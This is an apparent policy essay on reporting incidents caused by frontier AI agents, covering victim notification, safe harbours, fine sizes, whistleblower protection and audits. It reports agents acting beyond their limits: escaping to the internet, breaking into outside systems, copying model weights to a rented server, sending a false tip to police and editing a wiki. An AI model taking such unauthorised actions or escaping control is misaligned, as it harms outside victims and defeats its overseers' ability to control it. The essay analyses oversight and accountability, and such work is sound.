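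If the agent has released something that others then pick up, public notice may be the only way to reach everyone affected. TechRadar's contributor mentions a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, that reached a security company and 14 other systems. The maker of such a package may see the addresses of the machines it ran on without knowing who owns them. A public warning with the package's name and version lets any owner check their machines in a few minutes.

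Hugging Face had the opposite problem in July, when it could not tell whose agents had broken in. A developer could make its agents easier to recognise by sending their traffic from published addresses or attaching a digital signature to each request. The State Department could then have spotted the visa applications on arrival. But this works only while the agent uses its normal connection. An agent that has escaped and is using stolen accounts on other companies' machines won't have these identifiers.

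For escaped agents, letting the victim ask developers whether the agent is theirs would be more useful. The October practices advise developers to create a channel through which affected outsiders can send them information, but with only these channels, the victim would have to contact each developer separately. An authority could instead send the victim's evidence to every frontier developer and require each to search its logs and answer within two days.

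The evidence would have to be specific. If a developer's agents make a million outside requests a day, about 12 go out every second, so a match on time alone would prove almost nothing. A match on the time, the destination and an unusual line of code would be close to conclusive. The system would help most when the developer did not know anything was wrong.

This method fails if the developer has lost the relevant logs or searches the wrong batch. It also fails with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. According to MeriTalk, NIST may develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do, but that work is at an early stage. Until such practices exist, some victims will not find out whose agent harmed them. An authority could record their cases so that a match can still be made later.

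### Do the federal practices serve victims?

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is intended primarily for organisations that train or test agents. The Mitiga executive argues that the October practices are written from the laboratory's perspective. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

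The executive is right that the practices are addressed to laboratories, but they can still protect other people. He acknowledges that they tell laboratories to notify victims. According to National Law Review, developers should notify parties whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. In July, that would have covered both Hugging Face and the Modal customer whose application the agents got into. Developers should also give the victims' technical staff timelines and transcripts, which is more than most victims of an ordinary cyberattack could expect.

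The criticism of what the practices leave out is stronger. They are voluntary, and National Law Review's summary mentions neither a deadline for telling a victim nor individuals such as the clinic's patients. The practices recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so a company could take 84 days and claim to have followed that advice.

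The false tip exposes another gap. The agencies' definition of a control incident can include unauthorised communication with outsiders, but only if the agent compromised an explicit or implicit policy of its operator. Anthropic's instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so the company could dispute whether the tip qualified. The model also hadn't compromised or exploited the police department's systems in any ordinary sense. Anthropic told the police anyway, but a less forthcoming company could conclude from the practices that it didn't need to.

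Excluding actions directed by an attacker also makes little sense from a victim's point of view, because a clinic that has lost its records needs to be warned no matter who instructed the agent.

Many of the executive's recommendations are for potential victims. He advises them to keep logs longer, make themselves easy for laboratories to contact, and write notification terms into contracts with agent suppliers. This is sensible for a large company, but it is also the kind of work that security companies like his sell. A small clinic is unlikely to do most of it, and shouldn't have to prepare for experiments it has no part in. It would be fairer to require developers to notify, within 72 hours of finding out, anyone whose systems their agents entered or who received false information from their agents.

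## Legal protection for those who report and penalties for silence

A developer can warn a victim without describing its own mistakes, but a report that helps other developers usually has to explain them. For the developer whose agent copied a model's weights to a rented server, the most useful sentence in the report might be "Our monitor recorded the transfer three weeks before anyone read the alert." Other developers would then check for unread alerts of their own, but a lawyer suing the company would quote the sentence as evidence of carelessness.

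The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) penalises large developers for failing to report an incident and for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that had promised to read serious alerts promptly could therefore avoid one fine by reporting an incident but risk another if the report showed that it had read an alert late.

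Safe harbours are meant to ease this problem by limiting how others may use a report against the company that filed it. They vary a lot in how much protection they give.

### Four kinds of safe harbour

The mildest legal protection exempts reports from public-records requests. SB 53 does this for incident reports, developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports from employees. Journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers therefore can't get these documents through a records request to the state. But the law doesn't bar the use of a report as evidence. The attorney general, the only person who can sue for SB 53's fines, evidently has access to reports, since the law lets him pass them on. A plaintiff could also ask a court to order the company to hand over its copy.

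A company could abuse this secrecy by reporting a failure to the state and then telling journalists that it can't discuss a confidential matter, even though the exemption limits only what the state must release. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA argues that confidential AI reports will work only if they produce public lessons.

A stronger safe harbour stops courts and regulators from using the report as evidence. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, has a rule like this that covers the report and any document the company created solely to prepare it, but not records that existed anyway. In the example, a plaintiff couldn't quote the report's sentence about the unread alert, but could still demand the monitoring log, question the engineers and use whatever the owner of the rented server had kept.

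Protection should be limited to documents created for the report because a company might otherwise attach every damaging email it had and claim that all of them were protected. It is harder to decide whether prosecutors may use a report to find other evidence. If a report gives a server's address and prosecutors obtain the server's records, a narrow rule would let them use those records, while a wide rule would require them to prove that they would have found the server anyway, which could be nearly impossible. The wide rule would encourage more candour, but a company that expected an investigation could file a very full report first to make the evidence unusable.

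When penalties are reduced for prompt reports, prosecutors may still use the report, but the company pays less. The reduction has to apply to other violations that the report reveals, such as a broken promise to read alerts, because a company that reports on time doesn't owe the fine for silence. The reduction doesn't affect private lawsuits.

Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental regulation as one model for AI safe harbours. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. It excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the company must come forward before an outsider would have exposed the violation. All these conditions would suit AI. Without them,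 a developer could skimp on security and rely on reduced fines by reporting each resulting incident on time, or disclose an incident only when a newspaper was about to reveal it.

The last kind is immunity for sharing information in good faith. It protects a company from lawsuits over the sharing itself, such as a competitor's claim that a warning broke competition law. It shouldn't protect the company from liability for the incident. If OpenAI had sent other developers a warning about its agents in June, this immunity would have covered the warning but not the later damage to Hugging Face. The likely abuse is passing off other information as a warning, such as customers' personal data or news of a delayed product.

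Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". A legislature could interpret that phrase as covering only liability for sending the report, or also liability for anything the report reveals. Under the broader reading, a victim might lose the right to compensation because the company responsible had reported the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead favours liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbour, though it calls this the hardest part of the framework to define. The two positions are compatible if the safe harbour covers only the act of reporting.

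### An American safe harbour that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American example of immunity for sharing information. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act protects companies from antitrust and other liability for sharing, exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information requests, and lets companies keep legal privilege over what they share.

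But the Act has become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the renewal signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore covered, but they could not have known they would be when they shared it.

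On 3 December 2026, eight days before the current extension ends, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a vote on a government funding bill that might also include the annual defence bill. He said the text might come out that weekend, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Either part could include another extension. MeriTalk reports that the House's version of the defence bill would also add a definition of AI to the Act, but a definition alone would not bring control incidents under the Act's protection.

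The lapses offer a rough test of how much the immunity matters. Companies kept sharing threat information during the 2025 gap but had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

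This only weakly supports the view that safe harbours are essential. The companies in Daniel's alliance already had contracts and habits of sharing, and many probably expected Congress to renew the Act. Frontier developers deciding whether to disclose a new kind of failure are more like the newcomers he worried about. Industry groups regard the protection as important. In a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), they said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on it.

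A private exchange can't create legal immunity by itself. SAFE, the industry alliance's planned exchange for AI incidents, offers no formal safe harbour to companies that disclose incidents, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. Its organisers could promise not to identify a member, but a court could still order them to hand over the information they held.

### A deposit and a pilot

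Kolt and colleagues also propose a returnable deposit for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay the deposit before joining and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. A deposit is easier to enforce than a fine because the scheme already holds the money and doesn't have to sue for it.

The deposit deters concealment less as the developer gets it back. Suppose a developer deposits $20 million and receives $5 million at the end of each year. Hiding an incident would save it $2 million (the gap between cost and benefit in the earlier example of six developers), and there is a one in five chance that the scheme would find out. The developer needs at least $10 million at stake to make honesty worthwhile. It has that much for the first three years, but only $5 million in the fourth. A scheme could solve this by holding a fixed sum until some years after the developer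 leaves, in case an old incident comes to light.

GovAI recommends a pilot of safe harbours, which makes sense because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose if they were protected, and a permanent exemption would be hard to withdraw. The pilot could start with near misses and with control incidents that had no outside victim, since a safe harbour would not deprive anyone of compensation in these cases. The state could bar the use of the report as evidence and reduce the penalties for what the company disclosed, if the company had kept its logs and repaired the weakness.

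The number of reports that identify an underlying cause, confirmed by an outside expert, would be a better measure of the protection's effect than the total number of reports, since companies could file more without saying anything useful. Even a small pilot could detect a large improvement. If developers filed 30 reports in the year before the protection and 30 in the year after, and the number that identified a cause rose from nine to 18, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, though it could also reflect better investigation methods or pressure from the press. The authority should also record incidents it learns of from other sources, because companies might use the safe harbour to report minor events candidly while still hiding serious ones.

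### How large a fine has to be

Safe harbours make reporting cheaper, and fines make silence more expensive. In the earlier example, reporting cost a company c = $3 million and brought it v = $1 million. If p is the chance that the company gets caught and F is the fine, a company that cares only about money reports when:

p × F ≥ c − v

The right-hand side is $2 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the company would stay quiet even if it were certain to be caught. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for other maximum fines to deter silence.

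| Maximum fine | Where it comes from | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; New York, first violation | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million | New York, later violations | 67% |
| $10 million | Earlier versions of both states' laws, first violation | 20% |
| €15 million | EU, for companies with turnover up to €500 million | About 13%, counting a euro as a dollar |
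| $600 million | EU, 3% of a $20 billion turnover | 0.33% |

Both states cut their fines before their laws took effect. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the reduction from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53. New York lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that the lower penalties apply to a failure to report. In this example, the original fine might have deterred silence, but the reduced fine can't do so alone.

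Hiding one incident could violate several laws. Fines from California and New York would total $2 million, just enough to make the company report if it were certain to be caught. If Illinois added another $1 million, an assumed figure, the company would report if it thought the chance of getting caught was at least 67%.

The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. But the European Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so it would probably fine a first failure to report far less. If the fine were 1% of the maximum, or $6 million, and reporting would cost the company $2 million, it would need to expect at least a 33% chance of getting caught for reporting to be no more expensive than staying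 silent.

A very large fine can also lead companies to report too much. If $600 million were actually at stake, the company would file even if it thought the chance of punishment was only one in 300. This may be partly why OpenAI told the EU that its agents had taken over a wiki, an incident it may have had no duty to report.

To impose a fine, the authority must also show that the incident was reportable, which lowers p. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden incident comes to light and, as in the earlier illustration of the July breach, a 19% chance that a court decides the law covers it. Then p is only 9.5%, and the fine would have to be at least $21 million. Clearer definitions could therefore improve compliance more than a bigger fine. California's deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq has published advice that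 company lawyers define it themselves.

Besides the fine, a company caught hiding an incident has to pay lawyers and suffers bad publicity. If these cost it $3 million, it stands to lose $4 million in total under California's law, and a 50% chance of exposure would be enough to make it report. This helps explain why a company might obey a law with a small fine, but the threat of exposure works best on companies with a reputation to protect.

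A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost from $3 million to $1.5 million, the gap would shrink to $500,000, and a $1 million fine would be enough if the company expected a 50% chance of being caught. Companies that stay silent must not receive the same protection, because it would make silence cheaper too.

Another weakness of California's fine is that SB 53 doesn't state whether each day of silence is a separate violation. The fine depends on severity, so a court could impose a larger fine for a long delay, but still no more than $1 million. A company that has already missed the deadline by a month may have little reason to come forward. American car companies that don't report crashes can be fined for each day of delay, and at the maximum rate the total would pass $2 million after 72 days. New York's new office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York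 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and may be able to clarify the point there.

### How silence comes to light

All of these fines depend on somebody finding out, and for an incident inside a company that will often be an employee. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

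LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an older California law protects all employees who report a violation of the law, including a failure to report an incident. Who is "covered" under SB 53 therefore matters mainly for dangers that don't involve breaking the law. It is unclear whether the term includes only a small safety team or also anyone who works on information security, whose work helps prevent the theft of a model's weights.

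The narrow definition of a critical safety incident weakens this protection too. A California employee who had seen OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May and wanted to tell the attorney general might not have been protected. The escape probably wasn't reportable, so the company's silence about it probably wasn't a violation. To be protected for reporting the danger itself, the employee would have to be covered and have reasonable cause to believe there was a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident. LawAI fears that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from speaking up. The employee's best argument might be that the company had broken its own safety framework, because that is a violation even if nobody is hurt.

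SB 53 doesn't protect some of the people most likely to notice an incident. Contractors often test models for developers, but legislators removed them from the bill. According to LawAI, companies that evaluate models aren't protected from retaliation either, so a testing firm could lose its contract for telling the state about an incident its client had hidden. The law also doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

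Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim they knew nothing. But if only a few people knew about an incident, the company could probably guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop it from trying to find out.

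The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for hiding an incident. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. The employee only has to show that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. Still, someone who expects years of litigation and trouble finding another job may decide to stay quiet. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000.

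Victims can also expose an incident, but only if they notice it, as Hugging Face did. Outside researchers could find the agents' edits to the German wiki because the pages were public, but they could not have found the same messages on an internal server.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that independent auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting. The federal FRONTIER Act would combine independent audits with incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. An auditor who examined a random 10% of a company's serious alerts would have a 10% chance of finding one hidden incident, but a 41% chance of finding at least one of five (1 − 0.9⁵). Audits are therefore more likely to catch repeated concealment than a single hidden incident. The auditor must choose the sample and check that the company hasn't deleted or downgraded any alerts.

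Each of these routes raises the chance that an incident will come out. Suppose that an incident with no outside victim has a 10% chance of coming out through an employee, 5% through a researcher and 10% through an audit. If the three are independent, the total chance is about 23% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9), and the fine would have to be about $8.7 million to close the $2 million gap. If there is also a victim with a 50% chance of noticing, the total rises to about 62% and the necessary fine falls to about $3.3 million. These figures are invented, but incidents that stay inside a company are probably less likely to come out, so deterring companies from hiding them requires either much larger fines or more people who can safely report them.
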